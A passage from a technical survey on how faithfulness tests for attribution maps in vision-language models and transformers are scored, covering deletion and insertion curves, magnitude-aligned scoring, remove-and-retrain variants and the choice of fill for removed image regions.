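Many papers then rescale the recorded scores $f_k$ so that the full image has the value 1 and the empty image the value 0:

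$$r_k = \frac{f_k - f_{\text{empty}}}{f_{\text{full}} - f_{\text{empty}}}.$$

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Map A, insertion | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Map B, deletion | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Map B, insertion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |

The AUC is the area under the straight lines that join these points, divided by the number of steps, so the first and last values count half. For map A, deletion gives $(0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25$. Map A does better on both tests, since a good map has a low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC.

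The first step of a deletion test measures the necessity of the top-ranked region, and the first step of an insertion test measures its sufficiency. Later steps do the same for increasingly large groups of regions, but only for the groups that the ranking produces.

Papers on transformers often use the terms positive perturbation, which is the deletion test, and negative perturbation, which removes regions from the lowest score to the highest. In negative perturbation, a slow fall counts in the map's favour. For map A it removes sky, road, cars and lamp, which gives the curve 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0 and an area of 0.81, the same as for insertion. The areas match because restoring the $k$ highest-scoring of $d$ regions produces the same image as removing the $d-k$ lowest-scoring ones, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains. Negative perturbation is therefore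 an insertion test run backwards if both use the same fill, but often they don't. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, describe the usual practice as starting insertion from a blurred image and ending deletion at a black one.

With hundreds of image tokens, removing one at a time requires hundreds of model runs. Yuan and colleagues, who tested their attribution method VTRACE on recent VLMs, divide the ranked tokens into 20 roughly equal groups, so one curve needs only 21 runs. They blur the selected image regions, re-encode the altered image at every step, and replace selected question words with a padding token. For an image of 176 patches, each group holds about nine, so the test cannot show whether the decisive patch ranked first or eighth.

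Their target score is the likelihood of the model's original response, whether or not it was correct, so the test also works for wrong answers. VTRACE's deletion area for images was 0.333 when the model answered correctly and 0.398 when it did not.

### What the area can be compared with

In the image with two cups, the answer to "Is there a cup?" changes only after both cups are removed, so the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 and its area is 0.75. The answer to "Are there two cups?" changes as soon as one cup is removed, so the curve is 1, 0, 0 and the area is 0.25. The order in which the cups are removed does not affect either area. A low deletion area can therefore result from a question that depends on several regions at once, rather than from a good attribution map. Areas can rank two maps for the same model and questions, but an area of 0.3 on one benchmark is not necessarily better than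 0.4 on another.

Walker and colleagues suggest reporting the insertion area minus the deletion area, because a map may do well on one test and badly on the other. If both tests use the same fill, the expected difference for a random ranking is zero, because reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking and the expected area is therefore the same in both tests. For the junction, the average area over all 24 possible rankings is 0.55, so Map B's deletion area of 0.50 is only slightly better than chance.

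*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on POPE, using the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B. LLaVA-CAM had an insertion area of 0.765 and a deletion area of 0.774, so removing its highest-scoring regions first did no more damage than removing its lowest-scoring ones first. The model's probability for a yes-or-no answer probably stays fairly high even when little of the image is visible, which would explain why both areas are high. The best methods in the comparison reached an insertion area of about 0.93 and a deletion area of about 0.37, but they search directly for rankings that do well on such tests. *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) also advocates this approach.

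Deletion and insertion curves fluctuate, so Yuan and colleagues apply a common processing step that replaces each point on a deletion curve with the lowest value so far and each point on an insertion curve with the highest. This preserves accidental dips during deletion and accidental peaks during insertion, which lowers deletion areas and raises insertion areas. Even a random ranking should therefore show some difference in the right direction. On MMStar, with only image tokens removed, a baseline method called ReAGent had an insertion area of 0.505 and a deletion area of 0.458. It is hard to say whether a gap that small shows that ReAGent's ranking reflects anything about the model. The gap for VTRACE was much larger, with an insertion area of 0.600 and a deletion area of 0.352.

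### Using the size of the scores

Both tests use only the ranking of the regions. Map A would have the same areas whether it scored the four regions 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 or 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, although the second version gives 30% of the total to the road and sky, which have no effect.

Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), the proposal of Walker and colleagues, adds a penalty for this. Let $m_k$ be the share of the map's total absolute score that the first $k$ regions hold. If the scores were proportional to the regions' effects, $m_k$ would rise in step with the insertion curve, and $1 - m_k$ would fall in step with the deletion curve. MAS measures the distance between them at each step and counts it against the map:

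$$\text{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \text{AUC}\big(r^{\text{ins}} - |r^{\text{ins}} - m|\big), \qquad \text{MAS}_{\text{del}} = \text{AUC}\big(r^{\text{del}} + |r^{\text{del}} - (1-m)|\big).$$

The first version of map A scores 0.775 for insertion and 0.275 for deletion, and the second scores 0.625 and 0.375. In an example from Walker and colleagues, two methods explain the class "warplane" for the same photograph. The noisy map had a slightly larger insertion area than the clean one (0.992 against 0.975) but also a larger penalty (0.183 against 0.067). Subtracting the penalty gives the clean map the higher score, 0.908 against 0.809.

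In general, no map can avoid the penalty in both tests. Restoring the lamp alone brings back 0.75 of the junction's score, while removing it alone takes away 0.5. A map therefore avoids the penalty in the insertion test only if it gives the lamp 75% of the total, and in the deletion test only if it gives the lamp 50%. Both tests penalise the lamp's Shapley value, which is 62.5%. MAS rewards proportional scores, but when regions carry overlapping information, the two tests require different proportions.

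Walker and colleagues also fault the older tests because adding a constant to every score leaves the result unchanged. Whether this is a failure depends on the attribution method. RISE maps give irrelevant pixels a nonzero score by design, which amounts to adding such a constant, and MAS penalises them for it.

They also tested consistency by scoring three maps for each of 5,000 images and measuring how well the rankings agreed across images, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a convolutional network on ImageNet, MAS raised agreement from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. MAS is therefore more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, since a metric that always ranked the sparsest map first would also be highly consistent.

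### The LXMERT and VisualBERT experiments

Chefer and colleagues established how these tests are run on transformers that combine images and text. They drew 10,000 random questions from the VQA validation set and computed attribution maps for LXMERT and VisualBERT with several methods. They removed tokens step by step, in one test starting with the highest-scoring and in another with the lowest-scoring, and recorded the model's mean accuracy. They tested each modality separately, keeping the whole question while removing image tokens and the whole image while removing question tokens.

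Among the rivals were raw attention, rollout and Grad-CAM. Partial LRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation to weight the heads of the final layer. Transformer attribution, an earlier method by the same team, combines such relevance values with gradients in every layer. The areas for LXMERT, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Method | Image, positive (lower is better) | Image, negative (higher is better) | Text, positive (lower is better) | Text, negative (higher is better) |
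|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |
| Transformer attribution | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| Partial LRP | 52.82 | 60.90 | 24.22 | 45.15 |
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 34.14 | 37.99 |

Gradient-weighted attention came first in all four columns. Its lead over Transformer attribution is clearest for LXMERT's images, where the co-attention layers matter and Transformer attribution has no rule for them. The two methods performed about equally on LXMERT's text and on images for VisualBERT, which has no co-attention, but gradient-weighted attention did noticeably better on VisualBERT's text. With 10,000 questions, the sampling error of an accuracy near 60% is about half a percentage point, and probably less when two methods are compared on the same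 questions, so the lead for LXMERT's images is unlikely to be luck.

The gap between the negative and positive areas is 12.1 points for gradient-weighted attention on images, but only 1.4 for rollout and 0.9 for Grad-CAM, so the order in which those two methods rank the image regions hardly mattered. For text, rollout's gap is negative, meaning that removing the words it ranked highest did less damage than removing the words it ranked lowest.

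Chefer and colleagues also ran their method without accumulating relevance across layers, keeping only the newest layer's contribution. The image areas were then 60.40 and 60.41, and both text areas were 41.72, so the ranking carried essentially no information about the answer.

In the negative image test, LXMERT kept most of its accuracy after more than 80% of the image tokens were removed. Its image input is only 36 detected objects, so about seven were enough. Chefer and colleagues note that the top-ranked region alone is usually enough for the model to produce its answer, and that simplified versions of their method usually rank the same region first. This explains why the simplified versions scored so similarly. For example, leaving out the rescaling of accumulated values changed the negative image area from 63.24 to 62.49, a slight loss, and the positive one from 51.10 to 50.60, a slight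 gain.

In *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) repeated this protocol on LXMERT with 10,000 VQA questions to test a method that simplifies gradient-weighted attention. They offer the scores "for reference only" because they distrust scores of this kind. Their main evidence comes from a segmentation test, in which they turned maps for an object detector into masks. Adding a step that made the maps look noisier raised the average precision from 11.6 to 13.2. When they lowered the threshold for turning a map into a mask, the average precision was higher without that step (8.9 versus 7.3).

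This is a good reason to distrust segmentation scores that depend on a threshold, but deletion tests don't use one. Cui and colleagues also believe that the positive image test of Chefer and colleagues favours Transformer attribution, which would conflict with the example images. The areas in the table above show the opposite (51.10 against 52.75). Besides, a cleaner look only makes an explanation more plausible, and a sound test of faithfulness can rank the methods differently.

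### The floor under the curve

Accuracy in these experiments never fell to zero, even when every token of one modality was removed. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the other modality, which stays intact. A model asked "What colour is the banana?" without an image can answer "yellow" and will usually be right. This language prior sets a minimum accuracy for every curve in the image tests.

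If the model answers the banana question correctly at every step, its curve is flat at 1 whatever the map looks like. Such questions add the same amount to every method's area, so they do not change the methods' ranking, but they make the differences look smaller. If LXMERT answered 70% of the questions correctly with all image tokens and 45% with none, all areas would lie roughly between 45 and 70. The 8 points between gradient-weighted attention and Grad-CAM in the positive image test would then be about a third of the available range, although they look modest on a scale from 0 to 100.

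The floor also affects the 80% result, because the model would have kept some of that accuracy under any map. Only the accuracy above the floor is evidence for the map. Models with a stronger language prior have a higher floor, so their positive areas look worse even if their maps are equally good.

When the model gets a question wrong, removing tokens can't lower its accuracy on that question, which is already zero, but it can make the answer right by accident. Scoring the probability of the model's original answer avoids both problems.

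Rescaling each curve between its two endpoints removes the floor but amplifies noise when the endpoints are close. If the answer "yellow" has a probability of 0.950 with the image and 0.949 without it, rescaling stretches a difference of 0.001 to the full range from 0 to 1. The resulting curve is mostly noise, yet it counts as much in the average as the curve of a question where the image raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for image classifiers, leaves out images for which the difference is at most 0.000001. This threshold prevents division by zero but would not exclude the "yellow" example. Averaging the raw curves first and then rescaling the average would give such questions little weight.

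Tests can also remove image and question tokens together. Yuan and colleagues found that VTRACE's mean deletion area was 0.327 when they removed only image tokens and 0.187 when they removed image and question tokens in one ranking. The original response quickly becomes unlikely without the words of the question, so any map that ranks those words near the top gets a steep curve. The lower area therefore does not show that the joint ranking is better.

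Chefer and colleagues also found that removing words did far more damage than removing image regions. Without the question, the image does little to narrow down the answer. When the inputs ranked most relevant were removed first, the lowest area under the accuracy curve was 21.61 for text and 51.10 for images.

### Scores with the wrong sign

A region can also count against an answer. If a large green shop sign at the junction makes the model less confident in "yes", covering the sign raises the target score. A map that ranks the sign first correctly marks it as influential, but will mislead readers who take the map to show evidence for "yes".

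*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) checks for this directly. The test takes the region whose score in the map has the largest absolute value and computes its occlusion score. The map violates faithfulness if the two scores have opposite signs, for example if the map's score is positive but the model becomes more confident without the region. The violation ratio is the share of examples where this happens. Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on nine datasets, including VQA 2.0 and GQA, with LXMERT and VisualBERT among the models. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it from the sequence, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token or, for image regions, a vector of zeros.

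The table below lists the average violation ratios for transformers and the area under the accuracy curve from a deletion test that removes up to 90% of the tokens. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Violation ratio | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.581 |
| Input times gradient | 0.501 | 0.560 |
| Partial LRP | 0.461 | 0.471 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.477 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.533 |
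| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.551 |
| Last-layer attention times gradient | 0.287 | 0.538 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.265 | 0.458 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.212 | 0.451 |

Raw attention does well on the deletion test, but its top region works against the answer almost as often as a randomly chosen one. Last-layer attention times gradient has few of these violations but a poor deletion area. Liu and colleagues suggest that the standard metrics miss the problem because they remove many tokens, so one mistake at the top of the ranking has little effect on the result. On GQA with LXMERT, examples with and without violations had very similar scores on these metrics. Replacing a curve with its running minimum would make violations even harder to detect, since the rise after removing the green sign would look like no change.

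Attention weights are never negative, so raw attention cannot show that a region counts against the answer. Liu and colleagues consider this the main reason for its failures. On VQA 2.0, multiplying the weights by their gradients reduced the violation ratio from 0.40 to 0.06. Multiplying by only the sign of the gradient gave 0.27, and multiplying by only its size gave 0.25. Like raw attention, the size-only version cannot produce negative scores, so part of the improvement must come from ranking a different region first.

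Gradient-weighted attention also has no negative scores, so all its violations are cases in which the top region lowered the probability of the predicted answer. These cases make up about a fifth of the examples.

The violation test covers only one region per example and counts a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 0.5. It also cannot detect when a map's top region has no effect, as can happen when that region is one of two identical cups, because a change of zero is not a violation. It is best used as an additional check on the first step of a deletion test.

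### The comparison with random removal

A deletion test can also consist of a single step. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) built a VLM with a small added module that attends to the image at each reasoning step. To check whether the module's attention map is faithful, they measured accuracy on V\* after masking the regions it ranked highest and after masking the same number of randomly chosen regions.

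| Image | Accuracy on V\* |
|---|---|
| Unmasked | 83.8% |
| Random regions masked | 77.7% |
| Attended regions masked | 36.5% |

Masking the attended regions lowered accuracy by 47.3 percentage points, to 36.5%, but some of this loss would have occurred with any mask, because masks hide context and make the image unlike those the model saw in training. Masking random regions lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. Subtracting this estimate of the general effect leaves about 41 points that depend on which regions were masked. If random masking had also reduced accuracy to 40%, the 36.5% result would have shown only that the model performs poorly on masked images. V\* questions are multiple choice, and guessing should get roughly a third of them right, so 36.5% is little better than chance.

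The same reasoning applies to full curves. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025), which tests attribution maps for handwriting recognition, compares each deletion and insertion curve with one for random pixels. In the table from Liu and colleagues, the deletion area of 0.560 for input times gradient would be difficult to judge on its own, but the random row shows that it is barely better than chance.

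Random masking is a weak baseline on V\*, however, because the target object is tiny. A random mask will usually miss it, while a mask based on a map that locates the object will cover what the question is about. An object detector with no information about the VLM could probably cause a similar loss by covering the object named in the question. Training also helped the module locate the object, by rewarding it for matching the attention map of a separate vision-language model. Zhu and colleagues' result shows that the VLM needs the regions its module attends to. Comparing that result with the loss from masks placed by such a detector would show whether the map contains any information about this particular VLM beyond the object's location.

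## What replaces a removed region

On V\*, even random masks lower accuracy by 6.1 points, probably in part because the model responds to what fills the masked region as well as to the loss of the original content.

### What each fill removes and adds

Suppose a test removes the traffic light from the photograph of the junction. A black or grey rectangle hides every pixel of the lamp, but its sharp edges show where something is missing. Blur has softer edges but preserves coarse structure, as *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) notes. A blurred red lamp is still a red smudge, which may be enough for the model to answer "Is the traffic light red?". The deletion curve can then stay high even if the map correctly ranks the lamp first.

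Filling a region with its own average colour has the same weakness. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that this hid less from an image classifier than covering all regions with one fixed colour. The difference grew as the regions shrank, because small regions are already nearly uniform.

An image generator can paint over a traffic light without leaving a visible hole, but the generator determines what appears there. It might paint another traffic light, since junctions usually have one. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects this way to see how descriptions change, warns that a generator may also alter the image outside the mask.

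Researchers with access to a VLM's internals can replace image tokens instead of pixels. Image tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens, so a vector of zeros would be an unusual input for the language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) therefore replaces tokens with the average image token across 50,000 photographs.

A method can also drop tokens from the sequence, but the result depends on whether it does so before or after the vision encoder. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) drops them after the encoder, when attention has already mixed information between patches, so the tokens for the traffic light's pole may carry information about the lamp. *SpurLens* (2025) prevents this by dropping patches before the encoder processes them. In Qwen2-VL, it has to drop whole blocks of 28 × 28 pixels because each image token covers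 one block.

| Fill | What survives of the region | What it adds | How unfamiliar the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or one fixed colour | Its outline | A flat area with sharp edges | Very, unless training included flat patches |
| Blur | Colours and coarse shapes | A soft patch | Probably less, since photographs have out-of-focus areas |
| Part of another photograph | Its outline | Objects that don't fit the scene | Very, although each part is natural |
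| Generated content | What the surroundings imply | Invented objects, possibly changes elsewhere | Usually little |
| Zero or average embedding | What neighbouring tokens absorbed | Many identical vectors | Depends on the model and the type of input |
| Dropped tokens | Nothing if dropped before the encoder | Gaps in the grid of positions | Little for vision transformers |

### Damage from the fill itself

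The main objection to deletion tests is that the target score may fall because the image has become unfamiliar, even if no important evidence is gone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it.

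Comparing a map with random removal corrects for this only if both masks do the same general damage. A solid rectangle may not do the same damage as scattered pixels with the same total area. Severe damage can also hide any difference between the maps.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that when they blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. They then ran a deletion test on this network using its own attribution maps, those of an identical network trained from a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random maps. Predictions changed at about the same rate with all four, so the test could not distinguish the network's own maps from random ones.

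For the vision transformer, Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed regions. The model then mostly kept its original prediction or chose a related class, and its own maps did better than the other three kinds. This is encouraging for VLMs, most of which use a vision transformer as their encoder. However, a test that greys out pixels instead of dropping tokens doesn't get this benefit, and the language model behind the encoder may react differently to missing tokens.

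### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The method scores better when this network is less accurate on the altered test images. They repeat this at several levels of removal, training five networks each time.

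"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first compared feature removal with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. It used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone. In the retraining test on real photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

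Retraining changes what the test measures, though. If every training image of a junction lacks the traffic light, a new model can learn to answer from the cars' brake lights. Its accuracy may stay high, and a map that ranked the traffic light first would then score badly even if the original model relied entirely on it. ROAR measures how well the remaining pixels predict the correct answer, which depends more on the dataset than on the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, and that removing a feature may not lower accuracy if a redundant one remains. They argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model.

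The shape of the mask can also reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the map is correct, the test greys out the object, but the position of the grey area still shows which side the object was on. The retrained network learns to use that position, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score.

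They express this with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the altered image $x'$, the class $C$ and the mask $M$,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The test should measure the first term on the right, the information about the class that the remaining pixels add to the mask. The second term is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third term offsets the second to the extent that the mask is hard to recognise in the altered image. With a grey fill the mask is plainly visible, so the third term is close to zero and the second counts almost in full. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, a network given only the masks from one attribution method reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

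Rong and colleagues therefore make the removed region harder to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbour. Neighbouring missing pixels depend on each other, so their values come from solving a system of linear equations, which takes little compute. They also add a little random noise, which keeps a network from learning to recognise the averages.

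Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. With a fixed fill, the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new fill, their correlation was 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. They concluded that retraining was no longer necessary and named the test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. However, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and a VLM test may remove blocks nearly that large. Interpolating across such a block probably leaves a smooth patch that is again easy to recognise.

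Two removal orders can also agree because they share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71.0% with scattered pixels and 28.2% with the rectangle. Neither mask used information about a model, so ROAR would rank one uninformative map far above another just because it was compact.

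Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before testing them. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since blurring can average out noise in the attributions, but the random rectangle shows that shape alone has a large effect. VLM tests usually remove whole patches, which reduces the problem, but a map with one compact region may still have an advantage over one with scattered patches.

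### Fine-tuning once, and what a large VLM allows

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the many retraining runs with a single fine-tuning run on images with random masks that cover up to a fixed share of the input. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked regions, never more than that share of the input. With 196 patches and a limit of 10%, it would examine a map's top 98 patches by repeatedly removing at most 19 of them. The altered images therefore resemble those used in fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning masks contain no information about the class because they don't depend on any map.

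To check this, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to attribution maps and looked at whether each test ranked the noisier maps lower. The table shows each test's rank correlation with the expected order when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The signs are reversed from the paper's, so 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means the exact reverse order.

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
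|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal, no retraining | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the wrong order. The reason is unclear. Noise presumably makes these maps less compact, so the bias that Song and colleagues found should have favoured the clean maps. Random partial removal matched F-Fidelity in two of the three columns without any fine-tuning, so much of the improvement seems to come from removing less at a time. All of these networks were small image classifiers.

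ROAR is impractical for a large VLM because it requires retraining the model many times. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five networks each, for a total of 1,350 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared only eight methods, at five levels with three repeats, but even that required too many runs to do on ImageNet. F-Fidelity needs one fine-tuning run, which is feasible for many VLMs with open weights, but the test is then run on a modified copy of the model. ROAD and random partial removal need only extra forward passes, so they also work on closed models that return the necessary probabilities.

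### Scoring only the first removals

Another option that takes little compute is to stop the test before most of the image is gone. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, explain single words in a VLM's caption, such as "umbrella". They keep the original caption fixed up to that word and record the word's log-probability $s$ after removing the top 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels. Without the fixed text, the model might write a different sentence for the altered image, one that doesn't mention an umbrella.

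Their justification is that for a small change $\delta$ to the image $I$, the score changes approximately in proportion to it:

$$s(I+\delta) \approx s(I) + \langle \nabla s(I), \delta\rangle.$$

With larger masks, unnatural fills and saturation may dominate the result. On Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the top 10% lowered the word's log-probability by 1.205 for the paper's own method and by 0.942 for TAM, an earlier method of the same type. The word kept a geometric mean of 30% and 39% of its original probability, respectively.

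Low budgets probably make deletion scores more trustworthy, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Replacing a patch with grey changes that patch a lot, even if the rest of the image stays the same. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, ResNet-50's predictions were already largely unrelated to the image once 25% of it was black. The comparison on Qwen2-VL-2B also lacks a random ranking.

The argument fails for insertion. Liang and colleagues report insertion at the same three budgets, but an image with its top 10% restored is still 90% fill. Low budgets therefore restrict the insertion test to the most unfamiliar images.

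Scores at the same budget are not necessarily comparable between papers either. *GLIMPSE* (2025) and *Saliency-R1* (2026) both test VLMs at 5%, 15% and 30%, but GLIMPSE restores regions on a blurred image, which already shows the model roughly what is in the scene, while Saliency-R1 restores them on a blank one.

### Requiring that the model was trained for the intervention

Madsen and colleagues turn the objection about unfamiliar images into a rule that the model must have been trained to handle the altered inputs. By this standard, a deletion test that paints grey over parts of an image is invalid for an ordinary VLM, and even a good result is weak evidence for the map.

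The idea comes from work on text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on inputs with masked words. Performance did not drop on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test supported the claim that masked inputs were no longer unusual for the model. Madsen and colleagues instead masked words during the original training of Steerling-8B, at levels from 0% to 100%. That training covers every stage of a deletion curve, including the fully masked input, and the tested model is the one people use.

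I think the rule is too strict as a requirement. Jain and colleagues retrained their vision transformer with half of the patches missing, and the retrained model behaved much like the original when tokens were dropped. Under the rule, a deletion test on the original transformer would be invalid, even though training for missing patches made little difference. Measuring how much random removal harms the model would be more direct.

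Training a model to handle an intervention does not make the result unambiguous. A model that has learned to treat a mask as missing information may guess what is behind it, for example by inferring a red light from the waiting cars. A small drop after masking the lamp would then show that the model can compensate for the lamp's absence, but the model may still have used the lamp when it was visible.

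### How far rankings change with the fill

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked several attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs under 40 test setups, which combined five fills, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods with the most relevant regions removed first, integrated gradients ranked highest when pieces of other photographs replaced the removed regions and lowest when a diffusion model generated the replacements. They note that someone could promote almost any method by picking the right setup.

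Blücher and colleagues measured the area under the curve for random removal to see which choices affected it most. The fill had the largest effect, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. The network still mattered, as the version trained with more heavily altered images coped well with flat patches that confused the other version. How natural an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how a model will react to it.

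One way to test a fill is to remove regions at random and measure the area under the resulting curve, taking a higher area as a sign that the fill is reliable. The diffusion model scored highest on this measure. But a fill that restored the original pixels would score even higher, so the measure cannot distinguish a harmless fill from one that removes nothing.

Their remedy amounts to subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as Walker and colleagues also suggest, with the same fill in both tests. General damage lowers both curves, so the subtraction largely cancels it out. With this score, the 40 setups produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The score takes no more computation than running both tests, so it is practical for VLMs too.

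Some attribution methods also fill in removed regions, and they have an advantage when the test uses the same fill. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with that fill and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), Xing and colleagues optimised masks for VLM answers using a blurred image as the default fill, so these masks would probably have the same advantage in a test that blurs.

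*Learn to Rank* (2026), which tests maps for transformer classifiers, averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. This makes it harder to favour a method by choosing the fill, but separate scores would also show whether the ranking of methods depends on the fill.

There seems to be no comparable count of rankings for VLMs, and existing checks compare fills for other purposes. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* repeated its evaluation of 19 VLMs with a very different image generator, and its main findings held. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), replacing LLaVA-1.5's visual input with zeros reduced hallucinations about as well as replacing it with a learned "no image" vector.

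*OmniTrace* (2026) compares ways of replacing removed input when testing attributions for models that take text, images, audio and video. For audio and video, blank input and average embeddings gave similar results. For text, replacing a random passage with average embeddings lowered the log-probability of the response by 1.70 per token, regardless of which passage was replaced, while blank tokens lowered it by only 0.03. This means that response tokens kept about 18% of their probability with average embeddings and 97% with blank tokens. *OmniTrace* therefore did not use average embeddings for inputs that combine images and text.

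## Scoring explanations of long answers and written reasoning

A deletion test has to track a single score. LXMERT outputs one for each possible answer, but a VLM that generates its answer as text outputs a probability for every token, and many of those tokens have little to do with the image.

### Choosing the words that count

Suppose a VLM answers "The traffic light is red." Blurring the whole image lowers the probability of "red" from 0.9 to 0.3 and leaves the other five tokens, including the full stop, at almost 1. The average probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.88. In a 200-token response, the same change would lower the average from 0.9995 to 0.9965. Multiplying the probabilities preserves the full effect of "red" but also accumulates small changes in the other tokens. If each of the other 199 tokens loses 1% of its probability, together they shrink the product by a factor of 7,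 compared with a factor of 3 for "red".

Cafagna and colleagues avoid this choice by comparing the meanings of whole captions. They point out that explaining each token separately would take one Shapley computation per token and still not explain the sentence as a whole. The weakness of their approach is the similarity measure. A sentence embedding may place "The light is red" close to "The light is green", so the similarity score could stay high even though the answer has changed.

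*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, by Xing and colleagues, instead measures which tokens depend on the image. For each token $a_t$ of the answer it computes a log-likelihood ratio,

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde I, Q),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $I$ the image and $\tilde I$ a fully blurred copy. The model processes the finished answer once with each image, so two forward passes give the ratios for all tokens. The target score is the summed log-probability of the set $\mathcal K$ of tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold:

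$$f = \sum_{t \in \mathcal K} \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q).$$

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 outputs Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of an artwork, but outputs Van Gogh when the image is blurred. Once the original answer begins with "Leon", the remaining tokens of the name stay likely even without the image, so the selection should drop them.

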